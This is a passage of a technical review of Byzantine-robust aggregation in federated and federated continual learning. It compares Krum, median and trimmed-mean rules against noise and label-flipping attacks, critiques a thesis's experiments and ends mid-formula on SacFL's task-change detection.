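*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) proposed a replacement for averaging called Krum and tested it on handwritten digits and a small set of spam e-mails, with a third of the workers malicious. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) credits Krum with resisting both "Gaussian" workers, which send random vectors, and "omniscient" ones, which know everyone's gradients. One reviewer on NIPS's page for the 2017 paper was unconvinced, because Krum did far worse than plain averaging when nobody attacked and did better only when a third of the workers were malicious, a share the reviewer thought unrealistically high.

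Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) tested the Gaussian attack on a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. Six of the 20 workers were malicious and replaced their gradients with zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 200. Plain averaging failed, but the network kept learning with every robust rule they tried. Krum was among the slowest, and two median-based rules did as well as averaging did without an attack.

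Noise this large is easy to filter out. The earlier formula for averaged noise, $\sigma\sqrt{m}/n$, gives a standard deviation of 24.5 for the noise in each parameter of the average gradient. With a step size of 0.1, one step would move each parameter by about 2.4 in a random direction, enough to wreck most networks immediately. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about milder noise, such as the standard deviation of 0.05 that Han and colleagues used.

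### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Krum requires the server to guess the number of attackers, $m$, among the $n$ clients. It then works as follows:

1. For each client's vector, the server computes the squared distance to every other vector.
2. It adds up the $n-m-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the client's score.
3. It keeps the vector with the lowest score and discards all the others.

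The score leaves out distant vectors because two attackers could otherwise work together. One would send an extreme vector that moves the centre of all the vectors far away, and the other would send that centre as its own vector and be selected. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring vectors instead of keeping one.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works if $n > 2m+2$, which allows three attackers among ten clients, and if the honest gradients agree closely. With three attackers among ten, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be less than about a ninth of the true gradient's length. This condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks while the differences between batches remain. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small.

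The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value among those the clients sent. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose seven clients, two of them malicious, each send a single number. In the first two rows of the table below, the honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. In the third row, their data are less similar and they send −0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.4. The honest numbers average 1.02 in every row. The trimmed mean drops two values at each end, and Krum uses each number's three nearest neighbours.

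| Attack | Attackers send | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −6 and 20 | 2.73 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Flipped labels | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Flipped labels, uneven data | −0.1 and 0 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |

All three rules resist the noise, which ruins the plain mean. They help only slightly against flipped labels when honest clients are similar, because the attackers' numbers are not far off. In the last row, the attackers' numbers are close to each other and to two honest ones, so Krum selects one of the attackers' numbers, and the plain mean is the closest to 1.02. This agrees with the claim in the title of Peng and colleagues' paper that averaging can be more robust than rules designed to be robust when the attack consists of wrong labels.

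Noise stands out even more in a real network because the network has so many parameters. A vector of $d$ independent noise values with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and two such vectors are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. For a million parameters and $\sigma = 0.05$, the length is about 50 and the distance about 71. If honest updates are only a few units long, each noise vector is far from them and even farther from the other noise vectors. Attackers who draw their noise independently therefore can't form a cluster that Krum might mistake for the majority. Noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ would have a length of about 1 and could pass as an honest update, but it would do little damage in one round.

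A client with flipped labels starts from the shared model and trains normally, so its update resembles an honest one in most parameters. Jebreel and colleagues found the same in the gradients, where malicious and honest clients conflicted mainly in the output units of the two classes involved. Tolpegin and colleagues used this in their defence by taking only the parameters that feed the attacked class's output unit and compressing them to two dimensions. Malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters, even with only 2% of clients malicious. The clients all had similar data, though, which makes the separation easier.

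### Flipped labels and recovery

The standard test of label flipping comes from Tolpegin and colleagues in 2020. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) evenly among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, had each train for one pass over its data, and averaged the results. The attackers relabelled one class as another and left the rest unchanged. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of dogs, a share called the class recall. The table shows how much this recall fell when attackers relabelled dogs as cats.

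| Malicious clients (%) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of recall for dogs (points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

With 40% of clients malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 6.9 points, and the model recognised more cats because it predicted "cat" more often. In a dataset of 100 classes, the same attack could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a targeted attack. Untargeted flipping, which Trinh uses, damages every class, so its effect on overall accuracy is easier to see.

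They also compared early attacks with late ones. The model recovered when attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds. When they joined only after round 75, recall rose and fell sharply from round to round, depending on how many attackers the server happened to pick. It could drop by 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more attackers than the one before, and rise by similar amounts when the number fell. On CIFAR-10, final recall after the late attack was about ten points lower than in an unattacked model.

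Late attacks did more damage because the model had no time to recover, not because it was more vulnerable. Averaged over three pairs of classes, final recall was 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when at least one attacker took part in the last round than when none did. An attacker that can make its devices available more often than honest ones gains from doing so late in training. When attackers controlled at least 10% of all clients and raised their availability, recall could fall by more than 20 points.

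Honest clients had plenty of correct labels to repair the damage. Each client held 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, about 100 of them dogs, so five honest clients trained on about 500 correctly labelled dogs per round. Over the 125 rounds after an early attack, they would have trained on a correctly labelled dog tens of thousands of times. In a sequence of tasks without replay, clients stop training on dogs as soon as the task that includes them ends. Attacks such as OBLIVION and BadSampler exploit forgetting even in static learning.

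### Noise and flipped labels in the same system

A more recent paper, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), tests both attacks under the same conditions. Ten clients with evenly divided data trained for 50 rounds, and five of them were malicious from round 15 onwards. In one attack, the malicious clients added Gaussian noise with mean 0.25 and variance 1 to their updates. In the other, they reversed the order of the labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), in per cent, from the start of the attack.

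| Rule | CIFAR-10: no attack | Flipped labels | Noise | MNIST: no attack | Flipped labels | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (FedAvg) | 67.3 | 31.8 | 12.2 | 98.4 | 36.7 | 11.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.4 | 33.2 | 13.5 | 98.4 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Median | 66.4 | 33.2 | 14.2 | 98.4 | 41.3 | 12.6 |
| Krum | 60.3 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 97.6 | 48.7 | 97.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.3 |
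| Loss-based clustering | 67.0 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Under plain averaging, noise did more damage than flipped labels and pushed accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Krum almost eliminated the effect of the noise. It also worked against flipped labels on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with Krum fell from 86% to 43%.

The noise attack was harsher than the zero-mean version that most studies use. The noise had a mean of 0.25, so five attackers among ten clients raised every parameter by an average of 0.125 per round, which doesn't cancel across clients or rounds. In a parameter that honest training doesn't change, the increases would add up to about 4.4 over 35 rounds, compared with a typical random drift of 1.3, which is all that zero-mean noise would cause.

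Half the clients were malicious, which is more than any of the standard rules is guaranteed to handle. With ten clients and five attackers, trimming two values at each end always leaves at least one attacker's value. The median fares slightly better. If honest updates are tiny compared with the noise, one of the two middle values comes from an attacker only when all five noise values fall on the same side of the honest ones. This happens for about 9% of the parameters in each round, which is apparently enough to ruin a network within 35 rounds. With two attackers among ten, both middle values always lie within the range of the honest ones, so these results are not evidence that the median fails at Trinh's share of 20%.

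Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers among ten clients, but it also withstood noise from five. It compares each client with its three nearest neighbours. Every honest client had four similar honest clients, while the noisy clients were far from everyone. Attackers that all flip their labels in the same way also have four similar neighbours, so Krum can't reliably tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy under label flipping was almost exactly half its normal value on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. That would be expected if Krum selected an honest client in half the rounds and an attacker in the other half, and Kritharakis and colleagues report that its accuracy on MNIST swung sharply between rounds. They don't explain why label flipping didn't have the same effect on CIFAR-10.

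The results with the plain mean are a rough check on the soft-label theory. When half the clients flip labels by the same rule, the true class and the wrong class tie, and a model that picks between them at random should keep about half its accuracy. The model kept 47% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 37% on MNIST, so something besides the tie also lowered accuracy on MNIST.

The last row of the table shows the paper's own defence. The server tests every client's model on its own clean data, splits the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. This defence needs no estimate of the number of attackers and lost at most about two points under either attack. But the server must have clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is easier to arrange for a fixed task than for one that keeps changing.

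### What uneven data changes

Every robust rule assumes that honest clients resemble one another. According to *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022), existing rules fail to converge on uneven data even without an attack. Suppose that one of seven clients holds a rare class and sends 7 for a parameter needed for that class, while the other six send 0. The mean is 1, so averaging lets the model slowly learn the class. The median and trimmed mean are both 0, and Krum picks one of the six, so the model never learns the class under these rules. The paper proposes bucketing, which averages the updates from small random groups of clients before applying the robust rule, making the rule's inputs more alike.

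When data is uneven across clients, updates from flipped labels are also harder to distinguish from honest ones, because honest updates are biased too, as *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) points out. Uneven data does much less to hide noise with a large variance. Updates from honest clients with different data may be far apart, but random vectors as large as those in Xie and colleagues' test are much farther away.

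In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) tested label flipping on a larger federation with less evenly distributed data. They divided 200 clients into ten groups, one per class, and sent each training image to its own class's group with a probability of 60% or 90%, and otherwise to another group. At the 60% setting, where the data were less skewed, and with 40% of clients malicious, their method, FedLAW, reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean, was the best of the older rules at 62.2%.

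FedLAW learns a weight for each client. It raises the weights of clients whose updates reduce the combined loss and sets a fixed number of weights to zero. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds, which is quick in a static system that trains for 200 rounds but is twice the length of a task in the Delft thesis.

In the more uneven of these settings, a minority of clients can become a majority within a class. If each group has 20 clients and attackers are spread at random, a group contains eight attackers on average, but about one group in nine contains eleven or more. When 90% of a class's images go to its group, eleven attackers are enough to mislabel more than half of that class. About one class in ten would then have mostly wrong labels, although attackers hold only 40% of the data. An aggregation rule that only follows the majority cannot correct this, because most of the clients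 with many images of that class mislabel them.

### When a few attackers matter

Researchers disagree about how much harm a small number of mislabelling clients can do. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that the attack is effective even when only a small share of clients mislabel their data, and the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* by Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) describes MNIST as highly sensitive to clients with mislabelled data. The opposing view is that averaging dilutes the effect of wrong labels to almost nothing. In support, Peng and colleagues found that one attacker among ten clients barely reduced accuracy on handwritten digits when the data were evenly spread.

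Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments count attackers. Each round in Tolpegin and colleagues' study used five clients. With 10% of all clients malicious, 42% of rounds would include at least one attacker, and a single attacker made up 20% of a round's clients, twice the malicious share of the federation.

The same figures suggest that most of the measured harm came from the last round. When at least one attacker took part in it, the final model recognised 57.5% of dogs, compared with 73.1% when none did, which is no lower than the recall of an unattacked model. If 42% of runs end with an attacker in the last round and lose 15.6 points, the average loss is 6.6 points, close to the reported 6 to 8 points. With 2% of participants malicious, only one run in ten would end that way, and no loss was measured. Averaging over rounds therefore dilutes the attack almost completely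 in a static system with evenly spread data, but a model that stops training right after a round with an attacker keeps the damage from it.

The choice of measure also matters, because overall accuracy can stay high when a model fails on a single class. The results for handwritten digits are consistent once the attackers' share of the data is considered. Peng and colleagues' single attacker held 10% of the data and did almost no harm, while Kritharakis and colleagues' five attackers held 50% and cut accuracy from 98% to 37%. The soft-label calculation predicts such a drop when attackers who follow the same rule hold about half the data.

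Dilution also requires correct labels for the attacked class, and there were none when Peng and colleagues gave each client a single class.

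## The direct test of both attacks in federated continual learning

In Trinh's tests on two continual learning systems, Gaussian noise and label flipping each lowered accuracy by only about 1% to 2% of its value, or less than one percentage point in most rounds. Other attacks by the same client did several times as much harm. Trinh concludes that label flipping becomes far less effective when tasks change, but the thesis includes no run on a fixed task for comparison, and the small effects have simpler explanations.

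### Five clients, one of them malicious

Each client holds an equal share of the CIFAR-100 data. Each task has ten rounds, and in each round the clients train on their own data for ten epochs before the server averages the results. The model is a version of LeNet, a small image network, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers. Trinh ran every attack on FedWeIT and federated EWC, without robust aggregation.

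*Attacking Federated Continual Learning With Byzantine Clients*, Trinh's poster about the same project, lists five clients, and a graph in the thesis also shows five, one of them malicious. The 20% malicious share is therefore a single client. Trinh assumes that malicious clients do not coordinate, but this makes no difference here because one attacker has only one permutation of the labels at a time.

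Trinh does not report error ranges or how many times each run was repeated. This matters little for the strongest attacks, but the effects of noise and label flipping were small enough that chance could have produced them.

Trinh compared them with three other attacks:

- In sign flipping, the client trains honestly and notes whether each parameter went up or down. It then sends back the shared model with every parameter moved a fixed distance the other way.
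- In task flipping, the client claims to train on the current task but trains on a different one, with correct labels. This requires data from other tasks, including tasks that honest clients have not reached yet.
- In incremental forgetting, the client trains on the current task with the EWC penalty reversed, so that it gains by moving parameters away from their values at the end of the previous task. The gain levels off as the distance grows, which keeps the client from abandoning the current task altogether.

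### What an APD of 2% means

The thesis summarises each attack by its average percentage difference (APD). Let $b_r$ be cumulative accuracy after round $r$ without an attack, and $a_r$ the accuracy with one. Over $R$ rounds,

$$\text{APD} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{b_r-a_r}{a_r}$$

The formula divides by the attacked accuracy, so it gives a larger number than the usual relative drop. If accuracy falls from 50% to 38.55%, the relative drop is 22.9%, but the APD is 29.7%. An APD of $x$ corresponds to an average relative drop of $x/(1+x)$ if the ratio between the two accuracies is the same in every round, and to a smaller one if the ratio varies.

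Each cell in the table below lists FedWeIT first and federated EWC second. The APD values come from the thesis, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last two columns show the loss in percentage points for a model that would have reached 50% or 5% without the attack.

| Attack | APD (%) | Relative drop (%) | Points lost at 50% | Points lost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.8 / 0.9 | 1.8 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
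| Label flipping | 2.3 / 1.4 | 2.2 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
| Incremental forgetting | 9.3 / 12.9 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 4.3 / 5.7 | 0.43 / 0.57 |
| Task flipping | 10.2 / 15.1 | 9.3 / 13.1 | 4.6 / 6.6 | 0.46 / 0.66 |
| Sign flipping | 29.7 / 22.0 | 22.9 / 18.0 | 11.4 / 9.0 | 1.14 / 0.90 |

FedWeIT's accuracy is near 50% only at the start. On most of the thesis's graphs for it, the scale runs to about 50%, and accuracy is around 5% by the end of the ten tasks. If the model reached 50% on each new task and forgot all the earlier ones, its cumulative accuracy would be 50% during the first task, 25% during the second and 5% during the tenth, with an average of about 15%. At that average, label flipping lowers FedWeIT's accuracy by about 0.3 points, and noise lowers it by slightly less.

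APD also weights every round equally, however low the accuracy. A fall from 50% to 49% adds 2% to the sum, while a fall from 5% to 4% adds 25%, so small random differences late in the run can change the result noticeably. If the thesis used all 10,000 of CIFAR-100's test images, an accuracy of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, twice the loss from label flipping at that level. Testing both models on the same images cancels part of this error, but separate training runs also differ by chance.

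The ranking of the two weak attacks, label flipping and noise, is unreliable. Label flipping's APD was 0.5 percentage points higher than noise's on both systems, and Trinh dismisses a similar gap of 0.3 points between task flipping and incremental forgetting as statistically insignificant. The gap between the two weak attacks and sign flipping is far larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

The poster labels the same measure "forgetting", although APD does not separate forgetting from a failure to learn.

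### Do changing labels behave like noise?

Trinh tentatively suggests that label flipping is weak because each task has new classes, so the malicious client pulls the model towards a different, essentially random target every time. Over the whole sequence, these pulls would behave like random noise, which would also explain why the attack did about as much damage as Gaussian noise.

Part of this must be right. Ten equal pulls in the same direction move a model ten times as far as one, while ten pulls in unrelated directions move it only about 3.2 times as far. But this is a reason why damage would not build up from task to task. It does not explain why the attack did so little within a task, where the client works against the same ten classes for ten rounds. (The thesis does not specify how often the client draws a new permutation. If it did so in every round, the wrong labels would partly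 cancel within a task too.)

The results for the other attacks in the thesis are evidence against this explanation. Task flipping also gives the model a new target in every task, yet its APD was more than four times that of label flipping on FedWeIT and almost eleven times on federated EWC. Trinh also tested an attack in which the malicious client trains on the final task's data throughout the run. If consistency determined the damage, this attack should have done the most, because its target never changes. But it did less damage than task flipping on both systems. Its APD was 6.7% on FedWeIT and 12.6% on EWC, or 8.9% and 14.5% without the final task, where the attacker's training helps.

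Trinh argues that task flipping is less noisy than label flipping because there are only ten tasks to shuffle but 100 classes. However, if the client shuffles labels only within the current task, label flipping also has only ten classes to shuffle.

One result does favour Trinh's view. When the malicious client trained on the wrong task, the APD was 10.2% on FedWeIT and 15.1% on EWC. Scrambling its labels as well removed most of the damage, lowering the APD to 2.9% and 2.3%. This is hard to explain otherwise, because a network can learn permuted labels as easily as correct ones, and the client's update should have been about as large as before. But without repeated runs or more detail on how the two attacks were combined, the result could also reflect something particular to the implementation.

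### Dilution by four honest clients

A simpler explanation for the weak effect of label flipping is that there are four correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one. The soft label is then 0.8 for the true class and 0.2 for one wrong class, so the model still classifies clear images correctly.

Few answers should change, even though LeNet gets only about half of the images in a task right and many images are therefore not clear-cut. Suppose the model would give an image's true class a probability of 0.45 and its closest rival 0.35, with the rest spread evenly over eight other classes. If the permutation sends the true class to one of those eight, the true class falls to about 0.37 and the rival to about 0.29, so the answer stays the same. The answer changes only if the permutation sends the true class to the rival, which then rises to 0.37 and narrowly passes the true class. A random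 permutation does this one time in nine.

More generally, if the other classes have a negligible effect, the attack changes an answer only when the permutation relabels the true class as its closest rival and the model already considered that rival at least three quarters as probable as the true class. The model was already close to guessing on such images, so it loses little accuracy on them. An APD of around 2% is therefore roughly what one would expect when one client in five mislabels its data, with or without a sequence of tasks.

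This calculation assumes that the clients average after every step. The thesis's clients make ten passes over their data between averages, and the earlier section showed that longer local training can let a minority of clients change the model's answer on hard images. The real loss could be larger than the soft-label calculation predicts, so the small measured effect is slightly surprising.

The attacker's share of clients alone cannot explain the results, because sign flipping and task flipping did much more damage with the same single client. The results also depend on how much harm an attack does per client. Sign flipping moves every parameter by a distance that the attacker chooses, and Trinh regards it as an upper bound because a server could easily detect such a drastic change. When a client trains on permuted labels, its data limits the harm it can do. It still trains on images from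 the current task and may learn useful features from them, whereas a client on the wrong task learns features for other images. This could explain why task flipping did more damage than label flipping, but not why scrambling the wrong task's labels weakened task flipping.

### Noise no larger than the weights

The likely explanation for the Gaussian noise result is that $\sigma$ is small, because Trinh derives it from the model's own parameters. If $\sigma$ equals the spread of those parameters, the noise that one attacker among five adds to the average is only a quarter as large as the shrunken honest weights, and many layers tolerate that much noise.

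LeNet's structure may make the noise milder still. By the layer sizes in the thesis, the two fully connected hidden layers have about 1.04 million weights and the two convolutional layers only about 26,500. If Trinh computed a single variance over the whole network, the fully connected layers would largely determine it. Common initialisation rules give smaller starting weights to units with more inputs. Units in the first convolutional layer have 75 inputs and those in the fully connected hidden layers have 800, so the first-layer weights would start about three times as large. The noise would then be weakest, relative to the weights, in the early layers, where errors usually do the most damage.

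Studies of static federated learning often deliberately use stronger noise. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients replace their updates with Gaussian noise whose variance is four times the squared size of the honest update, a factor chosen to make the noise strong enough to disrupt training. This attack differs from Trinh's in both the strength of the noise and the quantity it is measured against, which is the size of the update here and the size of the parameters in Trinh's.

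Task length may also affect how disruptive the noise is. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes random noise as most disruptive in later rounds, when honest updates have become more alike. Each of Trinh's tasks ends after ten rounds, when honest clients may still be making large, useful updates.

### A model with little left to forget

The thesis gives final accuracies only for a backdoor attack, in which the malicious client adds a pixel pattern to some of its images. The attacked model's final accuracy on clean images was 4.3% with FedWeIT and 5.3% with federated EWC. The backdoor hardly affected clean accuracy (the APD was 1.1% and 0.1%, respectively), so the unattacked models must have ended up nearly as low.

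Those figures suggest that the models retained almost nothing from earlier tasks. At the end of the run, a tenth of the test images come from the last task, so a model that got 43% to 53% of those right and every older image wrong would score 4.3% to 5.3% overall. The models also gave the attacker's chosen answer on 9.9% and 9.7% of marked images. This fits the same reading, because the rate would be about 10% if the pattern worked on nearly every image from the last task and on none from earlier tasks.

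Such low accuracy is common when a model must choose among all 100 classes. In *SacFL*, Zhong, Bao and colleagues (2025) also divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and ran several federated methods without an attack. Final accuracy was 1% for EWC, 5% for FedWeIT and 8% for plain FedAvg. Their own method, which keeps a separate output layer for each task, reached 32%.

The APD still shows damage to the learning of the current task despite this floor. If the model has forgotten all earlier tasks and an attack lowers accuracy on the current one from 50% to 45%, cumulative accuracy in the tenth task falls from 5% to 4.5%. The loss in percentage points is a tenth as large, but the APD is 11% in both cases because it measures relative change. The floor therefore cannot explain why the attacks hardly disturbed the learning of new tasks, and sign flipping still reached an APD of 29.7%.

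The floor does hide extra forgetting, which would distinguish a continual system from a static one. With one attacker in five and no EWC penalty, the earlier recursion predicts that after ten rounds of replacement by noise, a parameter used only by an old task keeps 11% of its value and accumulates noise of about $0.33\sigma$, three times what remains. That should destroy the old task, but the experiment couldn't detect this if the task was already gone, so the thesis may in effect have measured ten short static problems in a row.

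### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. The experiments in the table would take little compute with a network as small as LeNet.

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's target changes with every task | Flipped labels do much more damage when the classes stay the same | Train on the same ten classes for 100 rounds, and either keep the permutation or redraw it every ten rounds |
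| Honest clients outweigh the attacker | The damage is also small on a fixed task, and rises steeply once attackers who share a permutation hold over half the weight | Use one, two and three malicious clients out of five |
| The noise is mild | The damage grows with $\sigma$ while the malicious share stays the same | Multiply $\sigma$ by 3 and by 10 |
| The model has little left to forget | The attacks increase forgetting once the model remembers old tasks | Tell the model which task each image comes from, and report accuracy for every task separately |

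The test with three malicious clients would be especially informative because the result should depend on whether they share a permutation. If they do, the wrong class has a weight of 0.6 and accuracy on the current task should collapse. If each client uses its own permutation, the true class usually keeps a weight of 0.4 against 0.2 for each of three wrong classes, and most predictions should stay correct.

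Trinh's existing data could be enough to answer part of the question. During the first task there is nothing to forget and no earlier permutation to conflict with, so those ten rounds are a short experiment in static federated learning. If changing tasks weakened label flipping, the attack should do clearly more damage in the first task than later on. The thesis plots accuracy for every round, but its tables give only averages over the whole run, which could hide this difference. On FedWeIT, the average APD is 2.3%. If the attack never raised accuracy in later rounds, the APD for the first task could be as high as 23%, because that task makes up a tenth of the run.

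### Does label flipping become weaker when tasks change?

The static experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues give the best support for Trinh's claim. When 20% of clients were malicious, relabelling dogs as cats lowered the model's accuracy on dogs by 25 percentage points. If untargeted flipping lowered accuracy on every class by that much, the total drop would be many times larger than the one in the thesis.

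Besides the sequence of tasks, the two experiments differ in how clients are sampled and which labels are flipped. Tolpegin and colleagues picked five of 50 clients per round, so about a quarter of rounds had a malicious share of 40% or more. In the thesis, the share stays at 20% if all five clients take part in each round. The attackers in the static study also left cats correctly labelled, which gives "cat" an advantage it would not have under a permutation. A rival class then overtakes the true class once it is more than 60% as probable, compared with 75% when the attacker also relabels the rival's images.

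Other results from static federated learning look much like those in the thesis. Peng and colleagues found that a single attacker did little harm when the data were evenly spread, and Kritharakis and colleagues measured large losses when half the clients were malicious. The attacks also seem to rank in the same order in static and continual learning. Sign flipping did more damage than Gaussian noise or backdoors in the static setting of *FedSV* (2025), as it did in the thesis.

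Changing tasks may still weaken the attack, but a small effect at a 20% share is not evidence that they do, because the same attack might have been just as weak on a fixed task. To support the claim, Trinh would have needed to run the same network, clients and permutation on a fixed task. Trinh also reports no notable difference between static and continual systems for backdoors, but tested only continual ones.

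### Later tests of wrong labels

No later study appears to have repeated the thesis's experiments or tested Gaussian parameter noise in federated continual learning. Two later papers tested wrong labels in this setting, and their results make it hard to believe that label flipping is generally weak there.

Zhong and colleagues flipped labels in the second task of a sequence, in a system with 50 clients. Before the server averaged a client's update with the others, they measured how much it reduced accuracy on earlier tasks. After one pass over the mislabelled data, that accuracy fell by 65% of its value on CIFAR-10 and 45% on Fashion-MNIST. At the start of the next correctly labelled task, it fell by only 39% and 11%. The tasks contained different classes, so the flipped labels may not explain the whole difference, but a single client's update can clearly damage old knowledge. The thesis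 measures the model after averaging, when the updates from four honest clients have already diluted such damage.

Their results after averaging are harder to use. Their full method, which includes a defence, reached 48% accuracy over three CIFAR-10 tasks under label flipping, but only 30% in a separate table for the same number of tasks without an attack, so the two figures evidently do not come from comparable tests. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 15% with the attack and 64% without it, but these figures may not be comparable either. They also report no result for undefended averaging under attack, which is what the thesis tested.

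Wuerkaixi, Cui and colleagues (2025) present the clearest challenge in *Accurate Forgetting for Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning*. Eight clients each learned six tasks, with two handwritten letters per task. Some clients had random labels in their first three tasks. The researchers measured accuracy only on the last three tasks, where all labels were correct, so any loss of accuracy had to come from what the system had kept from the earlier tasks.

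Continual learning methods did worse than plain FedAvg in this test, and their accuracy fell quickly as the number of clients with random labels grew. On a clean dataset with the same structure, the methods that preserve old knowledge beat FedAvg, with 36.9% to 42.0% accuracy against 32.5%. The researchers conclude that these methods also preserved the wrong labels. Their own method, which stayed fairly stable, trains a generator to reproduce features from old tasks but gives less weight to features that look improbable for the current task.

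The scoring may explain part of the reversal. Methods that protect old tasks usually limit learning on new ones, and a test that leaves out the old tasks measures this limitation but not how well the old tasks are retained. That would lower the methods' accuracy even with correct labels, but it does not explain why they got worse as more clients had random labels.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues' setup also favored the wrong labels much more than Trinh's did. Their clients drew tasks at random from 26 letters, so a client with random labels was often the only one training on a letter. If the draws were independent, there was a 57% chance that none of the other seven clients was training on a given letter at that moment. The malicious share for that letter was then 100%, although the client was only one of eight. In Trinh's thesis, every class had four honest clients with correct labels, and by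 the end the models had forgotten nearly everything, including the wrong labels.

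## Experiments on detecting attacks when tasks change

An honest client that starts a new task sends an unusual update, and so does an attacker. A server may therefore reject new knowledge if it filters strictly, or accept malicious updates if it filters loosely. Gaussian noise is usually large enough to detect anyway, but the effect of flipped labels is hard to distinguish from a real change of task.

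### One new task and one attacker

Suppose seven clients each send two numbers, an update to a parameter used for an old task and an update to a parameter used for a new class. Five clients still train on the old task with correct labels. Their old-task updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and their new-class updates are all 0. The sixth client is honest and has started the new task, so it sends (0, 4). The seventh flips labels on the old task and sends (0.2, 0).

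| Rule | Old-task parameter | New-class parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six honest clients | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Mean of all seven | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mean without the most distant update | 0.87 | 0 |

The honest newcomer's update is 4.1 away from the median update, and the attacker's is 0.7 away. Every rule that limits outliers therefore discards the new class, and the filter that removes the most distant update keeps the attacker's. If the server loosens its limit to admit the newcomer, it also admits an attacker that sends (−3, 0), which would pull the mean of the old-task parameter down to 0.29.

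The attacker might also hold images of the new class and mislabel them. It could then send (0, −4) while the newcomer sends (0, 4), and no other client has the data to check which update is right.

If all clients start each task together, honest updates still resemble one another, so the server can look for attacks by comparing clients. Comparing each client's update with its own earlier ones would falsely flag every client at once. When clients switch tasks at different times, an honest client that has just switched looks unusual in both comparisons.

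Noise is easier to detect because of its size, but a change of task still helps the attacker a little. If honest updates to a model with a million parameters are normally one unit long but reach five units at the start of a task, the server has to accept updates of that length. The attacker can then use noise with $\sigma = 0.005$ instead of $\sigma = 0.001$, which has 25 times the variance.

Drift, a change in the data, can also do damage without an attacker. Forsman and Jakobson, in *Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning*, warn that when drift reaches clients at different times, it can degrade the shared model and make aggregation ineffective. Some detectors therefore don't try to separate honest drift from attacks. The detector in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) removes a drifting client from the round, whether the cause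 is malice, labelling errors or a real change in its data. This protects a model with a fixed purpose, but it also excludes new data that a continual system needs.

Pawlak and colleagues point out that most filters for cleaning training data assume that only a small part of the data is poisoned. An attacker who poisons one task in ten breaks this assumption, because all the data a learner trains on during that task is poisoned, even though it makes up only 10% of the whole sequence.

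### How SacFL tests a new task

SacFL, the system of Zhong and colleagues, judges a new task by what it does to old ones instead of by how unusual its update looks. It works in four steps:

1. **Split the model.** The last layer is the "decoder" and everything before it is the "encoder". All tasks share one encoder, and each task has its own decoder. Zhong and colleagues chose this split because the last layer changed most between tasks when they trained a small network on images of clothing.
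2. **Detect a change of task.** In each round, the client trains for one pass over its data. It then runs the same images through the encoder as it was before and after that pass, and adds up the absolute differences between the outputs. A sum above a threshold signals a new task, so the client needs no announcement from outside.
3. **Test the new encoder.** The client stores its old decoder, starts a new one and sends its encoder to the server. The server joins this encoder to the stored decoders of earlier tasks and measures their accuracy on proxy data, which are public data that stand in for the clients' old examples.
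4. **Respond.** If the old tasks lose too much accuracy, the system treats the new task as an attack. The client then limits how far its encoder can move, and the server switches from averaging to Krum until the next change of task.

For client $z$ at the start of task $j$, with tasks numbered from 0, the degradation in step 3 is

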